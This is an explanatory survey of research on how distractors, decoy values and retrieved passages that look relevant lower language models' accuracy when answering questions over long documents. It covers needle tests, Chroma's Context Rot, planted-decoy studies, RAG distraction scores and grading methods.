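# How distractors and misleading passages affect language models answering questions over long documents

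## What a distractor is and how its effect is measured

Language models often answer questions about text that a user or a program supplies, such as a contract, a folder of emails, or a set of search results. One well-documented cause of errors is material in the text that looks like the answer but isn't. Researchers call this material a distractor and measure its effect by comparing a model's answers with and without it.

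Suppose a company gives a model a 200-page file on a supply agreement and asks how much notice the supplier must give to end the agreement. The signed agreement, on page 140, requires ninety days. An earlier draft on page 30, under the heading "superseded", requires thirty. The other pages are delivery schedules, insurance certificates and invoices. The correct answer is ninety days, but the model may well answer thirty.

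The model's *context* is everything it receives for one answer, here the question and the file. Its length is measured in *tokens*, which are pieces of words. A typed page is about 500 or 600 tokens, so this file has over 100,000. The signed clause is the *gold passage*, the passage that contains the correct answer. The draft clause is a *distractor*, a passage that resembles the answer to the question but does not answer it correctly. The invoices are *filler*, text unrelated to the question and answer, which experiments include only to add length.

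Distractors differ in strength. A clause about the notice period for renting a warehouse would be a weak one. The draft clause is a *hard distractor* because it is close enough to the question that a model could use it instead of the gold passage. An email in which a manager writes that the supplier has to give sixty days' notice would be a *misleading passage*. Unlike the draft clause, the email makes a claim about the agreement in force, and that claim is a false answer to the question.

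### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The best-known test of long contexts contains no distractors. An experimenter writes one sentence, the *needle*, inserts it at a chosen depth in a long text about other things, the *haystack*, and asks the model about it. The code, *Needle In A Haystack* (gkamradt, 2023), went online in November 2023. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, describes the usual materials. The needle is a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the haystack consists of essays by Paul Graham. The slides *LLM Context Length Testing* report a run on an early long-context version of GPT-4 at 15 depths and 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall began to decline at the large lengths when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way into the text.

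*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models and found that they scored nearly perfectly on the plain needle test but much worse on the benchmark's thirteen tasks taken together. All had claimed context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half maintained a satisfactory score at that length.

The plain test is forgiving because nothing in Graham's essays competes with the sentence about the sandwich. A model can match "San Francisco" in the question to "San Francisco" in the text, since only one sentence fits. A near-perfect score therefore shows that the model can find a sentence at that depth, but not that it can choose between two sentences that both fit. Hsieh and colleagues test this choice in one of their variants. One needle gives the "magic number" for *long-context* as 12345, another gives the number for *large-model* as 54321, and the question asks only about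 *long-context*. The extra needles are hard distractors, and in the toughest version they make up the entire haystack.

### Where distractors come from in practice

Outside experiments, many distractors arrive through search. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system searches a collection for passages, puts them in the context and has the model answer from them. The search component, called the retriever, typically converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Passages picked this way may not contain the answer. *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy, 2022) gives the example of a question about what type of body Phobos is. A retriever may return a sentence saying that Phobos orbits Mars and another about the origin of its name. Both are close to the question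 in wording, but neither contains the word "moon". On the paper's harder question set, the best retriever of the time picked the required statements with only 47% accuracy.

Search selects passages that resemble the question, so it returns distractors along with the gold passage. If a question has only one gold passage, at least nine of the top ten results lack the answer. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, use resemblance to the question to make distractors of known difficulty. Their hard distractors are keyword search results that lack the answer. Their weaker material is either random Wikipedia passages or one repeated sentence about green grass. The *hard-distractor proportion* is the share of the non-gold text that consists of hard distractors.

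### Correct, abstaining, wrong

A response can be correct, an abstention or wrong. An *abstention* is a response stating that the model cannot answer or that the text does not contain the answer. A *confident wrong answer* is a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. For N questions with C correct answers, A abstentions and W wrong answers, the accuracy is C/N, the abstention rate is A/N and the error rate is W/N. The error rate among the questions the model attempted, W/(C + W), is also useful.

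Two models might each answer 70 of 100 contract questions correctly, but the first abstains on 25 and gets 5 wrong, while the second abstains on 5 and gets 25 wrong. They have the same accuracy, but the first is wrong on about 7% of the questions it attempts and the second on about 26%. For the company with the supply agreement, an abstention means someone spends ten minutes checking the file, while a confident wrong answer of "thirty days" could do much more harm. Some scoring rules therefore subtract points for wrong answers. Abstaining is still a failure when the gold passage is in the context, but it is the right response when the search has missed that passage and nothing else in the context answers the question.

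Many studies report only accuracy, and some prevent models from abstaining. Hsieh and colleagues ended each prompt with the opening words of an answer so that the model would continue it instead of refusing. That is reasonable for a test of retrieval, but readers cannot tell from the scores which models would otherwise have abstained.

Accuracy with a distractor present also means little by itself. The simplest measure of the effect is a difference:

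effect = accuracy without the distractor − accuracy with it

But adding passages also makes the context longer, which can itself lower accuracy. To isolate the effect of distractors, an experiment can replace filler with distractors while keeping the number of tokens fixed.

### How experimenters grade answers

The easiest method is string matching, which counts an output as correct if it contains any accepted answer. It rejects correct answers that are worded differently, such as "three" for "3". On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, Gao and colleagues found that string matching had rejected 36 correct responses in a sample of 200, or 18%. It also accepts some wrong answers. For the contract question, "Thirty days; the period of ninety days binds only the buyer" would pass because it contains the correct answer, "ninety days". String matching also counts all abstentions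 as wrong answers unless the experimenter separates them.

The F1 score is similar to string matching but gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that belong to the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced). If the reference is "cooler" and the model answers "cooler than the sun", precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4, even though the answer is correct. BehnamGhader and colleagues read 50 responses from one model and found that 32% were correct but had a low F1 score.

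Most recent work uses a second language model as a judge. Gao and colleagues gave the judge the question, the gold passage, the correct answer and the tested model's output. They checked 400 verdicts by hand and found that the judge had rejected 17 correct answers (4.25%), a figure that doesn't include any wrong answers it accepted. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that the company revised its judge's prompt until the judge agreed with human labels on over 99% of about 500 outputs. That rate probably overstates the judge's accuracy slightly, because the same outputs guided the revisions.

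Grading errors that are equally common with and without the distractor mostly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Errors caused by the distractor itself are a greater concern. For example, a model given two notice periods may mention both, and string matching would mark the answer correct whichever one the model recommends.

### When a distractor is a fair test

In any experiment of this kind, the text itself must allow a careful reader to tell the distractor from the answer. In the supply file, the heading "superseded" makes this possible. Without the heading, signatures and dates, the file would hold two clauses with equal standing, and the experimenter could not fairly count a model's answer of "thirty days" as a mistake.

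Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, stated the condition early: after the change, a human must still judge the same answer correct. They then tested it. Crowdworkers who answered the altered questions lost only 3.4 points of F1 when a randomly chosen distracting sentence was present. The two researchers also read 100 of the cases in which one system had failed, and found a single planted sentence that could count as an answer to the question. (Their program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".)

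Retrieved passages are harder to keep clean than distractors written for the purpose, because they may happen to contain a reasonable answer. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used Wikipedia passages that ranked high in a search and contained none of the accepted answers, but some of these "distractors" still supported reasonable ones. For a question about which team the quarterback Robert Griffin III plays for, the answer key listed him as a free agent, while the study's copy of Wikipedia listed him with the Baltimore Ravens. A model that read the passage correctly and answered "Baltimore Ravens" was therefore marked wrong. Liu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with only unambiguous questions, so this flaw does not explain their finding. Later studies checked their distractors more carefully. Gao and colleagues had a language model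 remove any distractor that contained the answer, even in paraphrase, and Chroma searched its haystacks for alternative answers and read the top ten results by hand.

Misleading passages come closest to breaking the condition. The manager's email explicitly gives the figure as sixty days, and a reader can reject it only because the same file contains the signed agreement, which takes precedence over an email.

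### The early experiments

Current designs come from a few studies from 2017 and 2023. Those studies tested models much weaker than today's, so their numbers are outdated.

Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to the Wikipedia paragraphs in SQuAD, a set of questions that are each about a single paragraph. To write the sentence, a program changed names, numbers and adjectives in the question, then combined the altered question with a fake answer of the right type to form a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and Jia and Liang put the sentence at the end of the paragraph. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, John Elway. The added sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a system that was strong at the time changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen systems, the mean F1 score fell from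 75.4 to 36.4. This is a worst-case figure, since the procedure tried up to five sentences on each system and kept the most damaging. The systems answered by selecting text from the paragraph and could not abstain. In the four systems that Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the failures were answers taken from the added sentence.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended this testing to arithmetic by adding one irrelevant sentence to school problems. They checked by hand that the solutions stayed the same. For example, they added a remark about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago to a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, writing out its steps, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's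 own topic (63.1%) than when it was about something else, such as a shoe size (80.7%), so the extra sentence alone cannot account for the whole drop. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, used synthetic problems with precisely controlled distractors and still found models significantly sensitive to them.

Liu and colleagues varied the gold passage's position among the distractors. With 20 passages in the context, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the gold passage came first and 53.8% when it came tenth, which was slightly worse than the 56.1% it answered correctly from memory, with no passages at all. Every model's accuracy rose when random Wikipedia passages replaced the search results used as distractors, because the random passages looked less like relevant text, but the gold passage's position still mattered.

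The pattern of a strong start, weak middle and strong end has not appeared in every test. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end, and that on long inputs they often did better with a gold passage in the middle than at the start. Position has its own effect, which varies between models, so experimenters who study distractors now shuffle the passages or repeat each question with the gold passage at several depths.

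## Experiments that plant wrong answers in a long text

A needle test becomes a distractor test when the experimenter adds wrong answers to the haystack. Chroma ran such an experiment in July 2025 as part of *Context Rot*, which covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, though not all of them in every experiment.

### One question and four wrong answers

Chroma asked, "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle contained the correct answer, to write every week. Chroma also wrote four distractors by hand, each wrong for a different reason.

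| Distractor, in paraphrase | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|
| My college professor's best tip was to write every day. | A professor is not a classmate. |
| My college classmate's worst advice was to use five styles for each essay. | The question is about the best advice. |
| My classmate's best advice, back in high school, was to use three styles for each essay. | The classmate was not from college. |
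| I used to think my college classmate's best advice was to use four styles for each essay, but I no longer do. | The speaker has taken the judgement back. |

A careful reader can reject all four, so the test is fair.

Chroma wanted a needle that models would find easily without distractors. It had written eight candidates and scored each one's similarity to the question, averaging across five embedding models. It chose the needle with the second-highest score. Models had generally done well on this needle at every input length, so their mistakes in the distractor test are unlikely to come from the needle itself.

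The haystack was either Paul Graham's essays or a set of research papers. Chroma also used a second question, with its own needle and four distractors, about which fast reranker (a program that reorders search results) is preferred for scientific domains. It tried both needles in both haystacks.

Chroma tested three conditions: the needle alone, the needle with one distractor, and the needle with all four. It inserted the distractors at random places. It used 8 text lengths and 11 needle positions, so each combination of needle, haystack and condition had 88 prompts, but only 11 at any one length.

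A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. When the writing needle was placed among the research papers, the high-school sentence lowered accuracy the most. With all four distractors present, that sentence and the "worst advice" sentence appeared most often in the wrong answers. When they failed, Claude models tended to abstain, while GPT models tended to state a wrong answer.

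Chroma doesn't explain why some distractors were stronger than others, and simple word matching doesn't account for it. The question has the words "advice I got", while the needle has "tip I received", so three of the distractors are closer to the question's wording than the needle is. The closest is the sentence that the speaker takes back, which repeats the question almost word for word. A model that only matched words should choose it most often, but it was not one of the two strongest distractors. The reason may be that "not anymore" is hard to miss, while "back in high school" takes a small inference, though models also chose the sentence with "worst", which is just as hard to miss.

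The accuracy results appear only in charts, with no numbers in the text, so the direction of each effect is clear but its size is not. A bigger weakness is that the test used only one needle for each of the two topics, too few to tell whether the ranking of the distractors might change with another question. Chroma also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells search infrastructure that customers have more reason to buy if models handle long texts badly. But it published its code, needles and distractors, so anyone can rerun the test.

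### The same distractors in a longer text

In Chroma's experiment, distractors reduced accuracy more as the text grew. The number of distractors stayed at one or four while the filler increased, so their share of the text shrank. Four distractor sentences of about 25 tokens each make up a tenth of a 1,000-token text but only a thousandth of a 100,000-token text. If their share of the text determined the harm, they would have reduced accuracy less in longer texts.

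One superseded clause in the supply agreement could therefore cause more wrong answers in a 200-page file than in a 5-page one, even though nobody has added a second draft. Chroma did not investigate the cause, but it found that a needle's position in the text made no notable difference when there were no distractors.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o and did report figures. They planted one target fact in filler text from an old novel, along with several "decoys", sentences that state a different value in the same phrasing. They ran ten trials at each of four sizes.

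| Surrounding sentences | Average length in characters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,952 | 10 of 10 |
| 300 | 25,978 | 8 of 10 |
| 500 | 41,954 | 8 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 84,668 | 8 of 10 |

The researchers read every wrong answer, and each one was a decoy's value. GPT-4o never refused or made up a value. This is good evidence that the model confused the decoys with the target, because a model that had only failed to find the target could have abstained or given some other answer.

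The evidence that length matters is much weaker. The fall from 100% to 80% comes from six errors in 40 trials. If those errors were distributed at random, there would be about a 15% chance that none fell in the ten shortest trials. Accuracy also stayed flat between 300 and 1,000 sentences, whereas the theory behind the paper predicts a gradual decline towards a floor. Ghaffari and colleagues call their fitted curve exploratory, and they don't report the number of decoys or any run without them.

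### Same template or similar name

In their next experiment, Ghaffari and colleagues kept the prompt length fixed and varied how the distractors resembled the needle. Each prompt contained 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens in all, and only one answered the question. The model had to give the answer and cite the record's identifier.

The questions were about characters from well-known fiction, such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" The gold record gives Dragonstone. The other 299 records came in four versions:

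- Unrelated filler: catalogue notes about objects.
- Same fictional world: facts about battles, family lines or geography, but not the attribute in question.
- Same template: the gold record's exact wording, "Authoritative record: X's castle is Y", for clearly different characters.
- Same template and surname: the same wording again, but for characters such as Robert or Renly Baratheon.

Ghaffari and colleagues padded the distractor records to a fixed word count and balanced the gold record's position across the beginning, middle and end. They used each question once in every version. The table gives accuracy, with the number of scored calls in brackets.

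| Other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated filler | 1.000 (51) | 1.000 (60) | 1.000 (about 22) |
| Same fictional world | 1.000 (36) | 1.000 (60) | 1.000 (about 20) |
| Same template | 0.889 (36) | 0.967 (60) | about 0.85 (about 16) |
| Same template and surname | 1.000 (32) | 0.983 (60) | about 0.89 (about 14) |

Distractor sentences that were merely on the same topic did not lower accuracy. A sentence about a battle in Stannis's world doesn't offer another possible answer to a question about his castle. Accuracy fell only when every record stated somebody's castle, and even then the two larger models answered correctly about 90% of the time or more.

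The call counts are uneven because many calls failed. All 240 GPT-4.1 calls succeeded, but 85 of Claude's 240 (35.4%) failed because of rate limits and timeouts. Gemma's service rejected 1,768 of 1,840 calls, mostly because the input was too long. Ghaffari and colleagues scored only the successful calls, and they warn that Claude's failed calls may have included the hardest questions. The counts in Gemma's rows are too small to support firm conclusions.

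Only Claude's drop of 11.1 points with same-template records clearly differs from zero (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 22.2 points), and it comes from four wrong answers. GPT-4.1 made two errors with same-template records and one when the surname matched as well. It cited the correct record all three times, so it had found the record but misreported its contents. Claude's citations were wrong as often as its answers, which is consistent with choosing the wrong record.

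Claude got all 32 answers right when the distractors were records about other Baratheons. This is puzzling because those records have everything that makes the same-template records confusing, plus a matching surname, so they should be at least as hard. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name is still enough to identify the answer. But it is also enough when the surname is different, so this does not explain why a matching surname would help.

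Chance could also reasonably explain why all four of Claude's errors were in the same-template version. If the errors fell at random among the 68 scored calls in the two versions, this would happen about 7% of the time. Ghaffari and colleagues did not test the difference between the two versions directly. They also point out that models may remember these facts from the books, which would make the task easier than searching unfamiliar records.

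The contrast between the first two rows and the last two is the firmer result. A distractor does measurable harm only when it offers the same kind of answer as the needle. Delivery schedules in the supply file are on the right topic but don't state a notice period, so they should be fairly harmless. A clause that gives another contract's notice period could do more harm.

### Adding decoys one at a time

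In a third experiment, Ghaffari and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, a sentence stating a random secret code along with 50 other sentences, and asked for the code. Some of the 50 were decoys and the rest were filler. The researchers varied the number of decoys and ran 15 trials for each number.

With no decoys, Gemma was right every time. Its accuracy fell to 0.67 with one decoy, 0.33 with two, and 0.07 with five. Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that a few confusable decoys cause most of the loss in accuracy.

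However, the decoys had exactly the same phrasing as the true sentence and differed only in the number. For example, a model might be asked for the secret code when the text contains both "the secret code is 48213" and "the secret code is 90576". The paper describes no label, date, speaker or fixed position that would mark the true sentence. Without such a marker, a person could only point out the conflict or guess.

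Guessing among *k* decoys and one true sentence gives the right answer with probability 1/(*k* + 1), which is close to what Gemma achieved:

| Decoys (*k*) | Correct of 15 | Accuracy | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
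| 35 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the 120 trials across the eight rows with decoys, guessing would produce 21 to 22 correct answers on average, and Gemma produced 26. The standard deviation for guessing is about 4, so chance could easily explain the difference. Scoring may also account for part of it. Ghaffari and colleagues noticed that Gemma sometimes listed several candidate codes, and such a list could be marked correct if they graded these trials by string matching, as they did in related runs.

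The steep early fall is therefore expected for a question without a determinable answer, since accuracy from guessing also drops from 1 to 1/3 with the first two decoys and then flattens. Gemma usually picked a number when it could have reported a conflict, which is a fault in a model that reads contracts. But the experiment does not show that a decoy distracts Gemma from evidence that would settle the question, because the text contained no such evidence.

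In a run from the same series that is more informative about distraction, the other codes had a different label, such as "backup code", and Gemma's accuracy stayed at 100% with 20, 50 and 100 sentences. Even a model this small used the label to find the right code every time. These texts were short, though. By the paper's figures, 400 sentences of filler came to about 5,400 tokens, so 100 sentences would be well under 2,000. Chroma's distractors also contained a usable clue, but they lowered accuracy, and the drop grew with the length of the text. The two results are compatible if models use such clues less reliably in long texts than in short ones, but nobody has tested the labelled codes at Chroma's lengths.

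The order of values in a text can also determine which answer is right. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models on keys whose values change repeatedly, where the correct answer is the latest value. Every earlier value acts as a distractor, which a reader can rule out because a later one replaced it. With few updates, models were mostly right, and their occasional errors tended to be values from just before the final one. As the number of updates grew, accuracy fell and the errors came from much further back, many from the first few values. Models also increasingly returned no value for the key at all.

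These errors occur on questions that can be answered. The superseded draft in the supply file is a distractor of this kind because it leaves an old value in the text before the current one.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) measured how much earlier values disrupt recall of later ones, and the reverse, in 39 models. Psychologists call the first effect proactive interference and the second retroactive interference. Proactive interference was stronger in every model, and the average difference was large, at 1.73 standard deviations. People who learn pairs of words usually show the opposite pattern. More than 97% of the models' wrong answers came with no sign of doubt.

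### Distractors throughout the text

When a test plants only a handful of sentences, most of the haystack is still filler, but the documents in real collections are often alike. In a folder of contracts, for example, nearly every file has a notice period. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this with a benchmark of fictional biographies. (This Yang and Huang are not the pair who studied arithmetic problems.) A program fills in templates with each person's birth date, birthplace, hobby, university, major and city of work. One biography contains the answer, and the others form the haystack.

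Distractor density here is the probability that another biography includes the attribute in question. If the question is about someone's hobby, few other people in the text have a stated hobby when the density is low, and nearly everyone does when it is high. The names still distinguish the people, so the question always has an answer.

Yang and colleagues varied the density and the position of the gold biography while keeping the length and the task fixed. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, on two tasks. In the subtraction task, the model finds two people's ages and computes the difference. In the other, each biography is in the first person and gives the name only at the beginning, so the model has to connect "I was born in ..." to the right person. Accuracy fell as density rose, more strongly in the subtraction task. The results are shown in a heatmap without printed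 figures, so the size of the drop is again unavailable.

The design avoids two problems in the other studies by keeping the length fixed and using text that always identifies the right answer. Its weakness is that it tests only one model, from January 2025.

In a second comparison, Yang and colleagues placed the gold biographies among Paul Graham's essays instead of other biographies. The same Qwen model scored 7.9% lower among biographies than among essays when a question required a single fact, and the gap grew to 28.3% and then 88.9% on harder versions that required more facts. Some of that growth comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct only if the model got every fact right. For example, a model that finds each fact 92% of the time would find all ten facts in a ten-fact question only 43% of the time.

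Yang and colleagues argue that the gap arises because a biography stands out in an essay, so the model can find it without reading closely. Competition between possible answers would also produce the gap, since the essays contain no other birth dates or hobbies to choose from.

Chroma tested 18 models on normal haystacks and on shuffled ones, in which it had put all the sentences in random order. All 18 did better on the shuffled text, with every combination of needle and haystack. This finding counts against one version of the shortcut explanation, in which a needle is noticeable because it interrupts the argument of the essay around it. Shuffled text has no argument to interrupt, so the needle should be harder to find there.

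Chroma called this surprising and did not explain it. The result suggests that models don't find a needle by detecting a break in the flow. A needle might still stand out through its subject, but Chroma's evidence on this is mixed. In Graham's essays, models did much better with needles about rerankers than with needles about writing. In the research papers, they did about equally well with both. Chroma considers two topics too few for a general conclusion, and the needles also differ in ways other than subject.

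The shuffling result also matters for test design, because many needle tests assume that filler is neutral. If sentence order alone changes the score, two experiments with the same needle, distractors and number of tokens can give different accuracies.

### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are from mid-2025 or earlier, and Chroma doesn't list any repeat of its distractor test on later models. Studies from 2026 that use other designs support the general finding.

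*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that rival statements cause most of the accuracy loss as the text gets longer. *UNREAL* (2026) used NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the sentence containing the answer shares few words with the question. For example, a question about who has been to Helsinki might be answered by a sentence about someone who lives next to the Kiasma museum, which is in Helsinki. The passage containing the answer was always present. Distractors picked by a search lowered the score more than the same number of random passages did, and the gap widened as the number of passages grew.

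Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested more recent commercial models by removing text instead of planting it. One benchmark was BABILong, which scatters short facts about people, rooms and objects through the prose of books. Arjmandi kept every fact and cut the prose until the text was a quarter of its original length. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 0.196 to 0.279 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.325 to 0.429. The scores of Claude Opus 4.7 (0.725 to 0.733) and GPT-5.5 (0.933 to 0.950) barely changed.

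The removed prose, which Arjmandi calls a distractor, is filler unrelated to the question. The sentences a model could mistake for the answer are the other facts, and those stayed in. The results therefore suggest that the two stronger models can ignore filler in texts of up to about 32,000 tokens. They don't show whether those models would choose correctly between a college classmate and a high-school one in a text of that length or longer.

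### What planted sentences can and cannot show

Planting wrong answers lets experimenters isolate what changes a model's answer. If two prompts differ by only one sentence and the answer changes consistently over many trials, that sentence is responsible. Errors can also be traced to their source, because each distractor contains its own wrong value. For example, an answer of "three styles" can only have come from the high-school distractor. This is rarely possible with real documents, because the same wrong figure may appear in several places or in the model's memory.

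The size of the effect generalizes less well because it depends on how closely the distractor imitates the needle. A distractor with an obvious clue that it is wrong may not lower accuracy at all, as with the "backup code", but the model can only guess if the wording leaves no clue. A drop in score measured with one distractor therefore applies only to that distractor. Measuring the effect of distractors in general would require many questions with several distractors each, at several text lengths. Ghaffari and colleagues also recommend testing each type of distractor at each length.

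Planted sentences also lack the surroundings that real distractors have. The draft clause in the supply file comes with a heading, a date and a place in a longer document, which could all help a model reject it. A stray sentence about a classmate in the middle of a research paper has none of these. Real surroundings can also mislead, for instance when an outdated policy has a more official layout than the email that replaced it. Tests with planted sentences could therefore make a model look worse or better than it would be in use.

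Planting wrong answers also can't show how often distractors occur in practice. An experiment that puts a distractor in every prompt measures only what happens when one is present. A company also needs to know how many of its own prompts will contain one, which depends on its documents and on the search system that selects from them.

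## Experiments with retrieved passages that look relevant

The strength of a planted distractor depends on how the experimenter designs it. In a working RAG system, a search program picks the passages that most resemble the question.

Suppose a company searches thousands of files for the notice period in its supply agreement. A superseded draft ranks about as high as the signed clause because the wording is nearly the same, while invoices rank too low to be returned. So the wrong passages that reach the model are the ones that look most like an answer. A better search program will find the signed clause more often, but the wrong passages it returns will also resemble that clause more closely.

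### Scoring a passage by how much it distracts

To test this, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave each wrong passage a score. They showed a model one question and one passage that lacked the answer. The prompt told the model to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is

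DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | *q*, *p*)

where P is the probability that the model abstains. A score of 0 means the model is certain to abstain, which is the right response here, and a score of 1 means it is certain to answer anyway. The researchers can read this probability without having the model write anything, so scoring thousands of passages is cheap.

A passage can score high because the model mistook something in it for the answer, or because the model ignored the instruction and answered from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore compare only passages for the same question, since a tendency to answer from memory should raise all of those passages' scores alike.

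The test used 4,700 questions from four sets, passages from Wikipedia, and seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. It excluded any passage that stated or implied the correct answer. The average distraction score fell steadily down the search ranking, so the wrong passages at the top distracted models most. Adding a reranker made the wrong passages in the top five even more distracting, because a wrong passage has to look very much like an answer for both the search and the reranker to rank it highly.

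Amiraz and colleagues also altered the search to look for passages similar to the question but dissimilar to its answer. These passages distracted models less than ordinary search results did, which suggests that resembling the answer, as well as the question, helps make a passage distracting.

Search can't supply a good distractor for every question, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some, in four types:

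- Related topic: the passage covers a nearby subject. For a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born, it gives his son's date of birth.
- Hypothetical: the passage describes a situation in which the answer would be different. For a question about the traditional fifth-anniversary gift, it describes what couples did in ancient Rome.
- Negation: the passage mentions a wrong answer and denies it, for example by calling it a common misconception that students pay no tax on earnings.
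- Modal: the passage offers a wrong answer as a possibility, for example that the builders of the Pyramids may have used an encircling embankment.

Among the written passages, the modal ones were the most distracting on average and the related-topic ones the least. This broadly agrees with the test by Ghaffari and colleagues, in which records from the same fictional world did harm only when they stated the same kind of fact. The match is loose because some related-topic passages, such as the one about Lincoln's son, contain a rival answer.

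Search with reranking produced the most distracting passage for more questions than any other method, but for about 48% of questions, another method produced a more distracting one. An experimenter who takes distractors only from search will therefore often miss the most distracting passage.

The seven models ranked passages in much the same order, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the distracting effect is mostly a property of the passage. But the size of the effect also depended on the model. For example, one question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A modal passage says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* even with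 the gold passage also in the context, although the distractor calls that belief incorrect.

### One distractor beside the gold passage

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether the score predicts mistakes in ordinary use by putting a distractor next to the gold passage. They called it hard if its score was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2. They took the questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages.

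| Model | Gold passage only (%) | With a weak distractor (%) | With a hard distractor (%) | Loss with a hard distractor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
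| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

A single hard distractor lowered every model's score by at least 5.9 points, with the 70-billion-parameter model losing the least. A weak distractor also added a passage to the context but lowered scores by only 0.5 to 5.4 points, so the extra text explains only part of the loss from a hard one.

The true loss may be larger, because the string matching used for grading would have marked an answer naming both films as correct. The cut-offs are also the same for every question, while the safeguard against answers from memory works only within a question. Some "hard" distractors may therefore belong to questions that the model tends to answer from memory whatever it reads.

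### Are random passages harmless?

An influential earlier paper, *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024), divided passages without the answer into distracting ones and random ones, which have nothing to do with the question. According to Amiraz and colleagues' summary, only the distracting passages lowered the quality of answers. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for the finding that carefully placed random documents can sometimes help.

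That work used short contexts, but readers can check the claim at up to 128,000 tokens using the tables in *The First Drop of Ink*. Gao and colleagues tested four models on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA (facts about people, works and places) and HotpotQA. Every context contained the gold passage, and shuffled distractors of 100 to 150 tokens each filled the rest. Each combination of question set, context length and distractor mixture had 200 examples.

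On Natural Questions at 4,000 tokens, it made little difference whether the gold passage sat among repetitions of the sentence about green grass or among random Wikipedia passages. Scores changed by a point or less for three of the four models, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points. At 128,000 tokens, the results varied far more.

| Model and question set | Repeated sentence (%) | Random passages (%) | Hard distractors (%) |
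|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 87.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 70.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 68.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 68.5 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Natural Questions | 91.5 | 91.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, HotpotQA | 90.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |

For Qwen3-Next-80B on Natural Questions, only hard distractors lowered accuracy, and random passages were harmless. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions, random passages alone lowered accuracy by 23.5 points, about two thirds of the drop caused by hard distractors. On HotpotQA, random passages caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy in every model shown. So the 2024 finding holds for short contexts and for some models on some questions, but it is not a general rule for long contexts.

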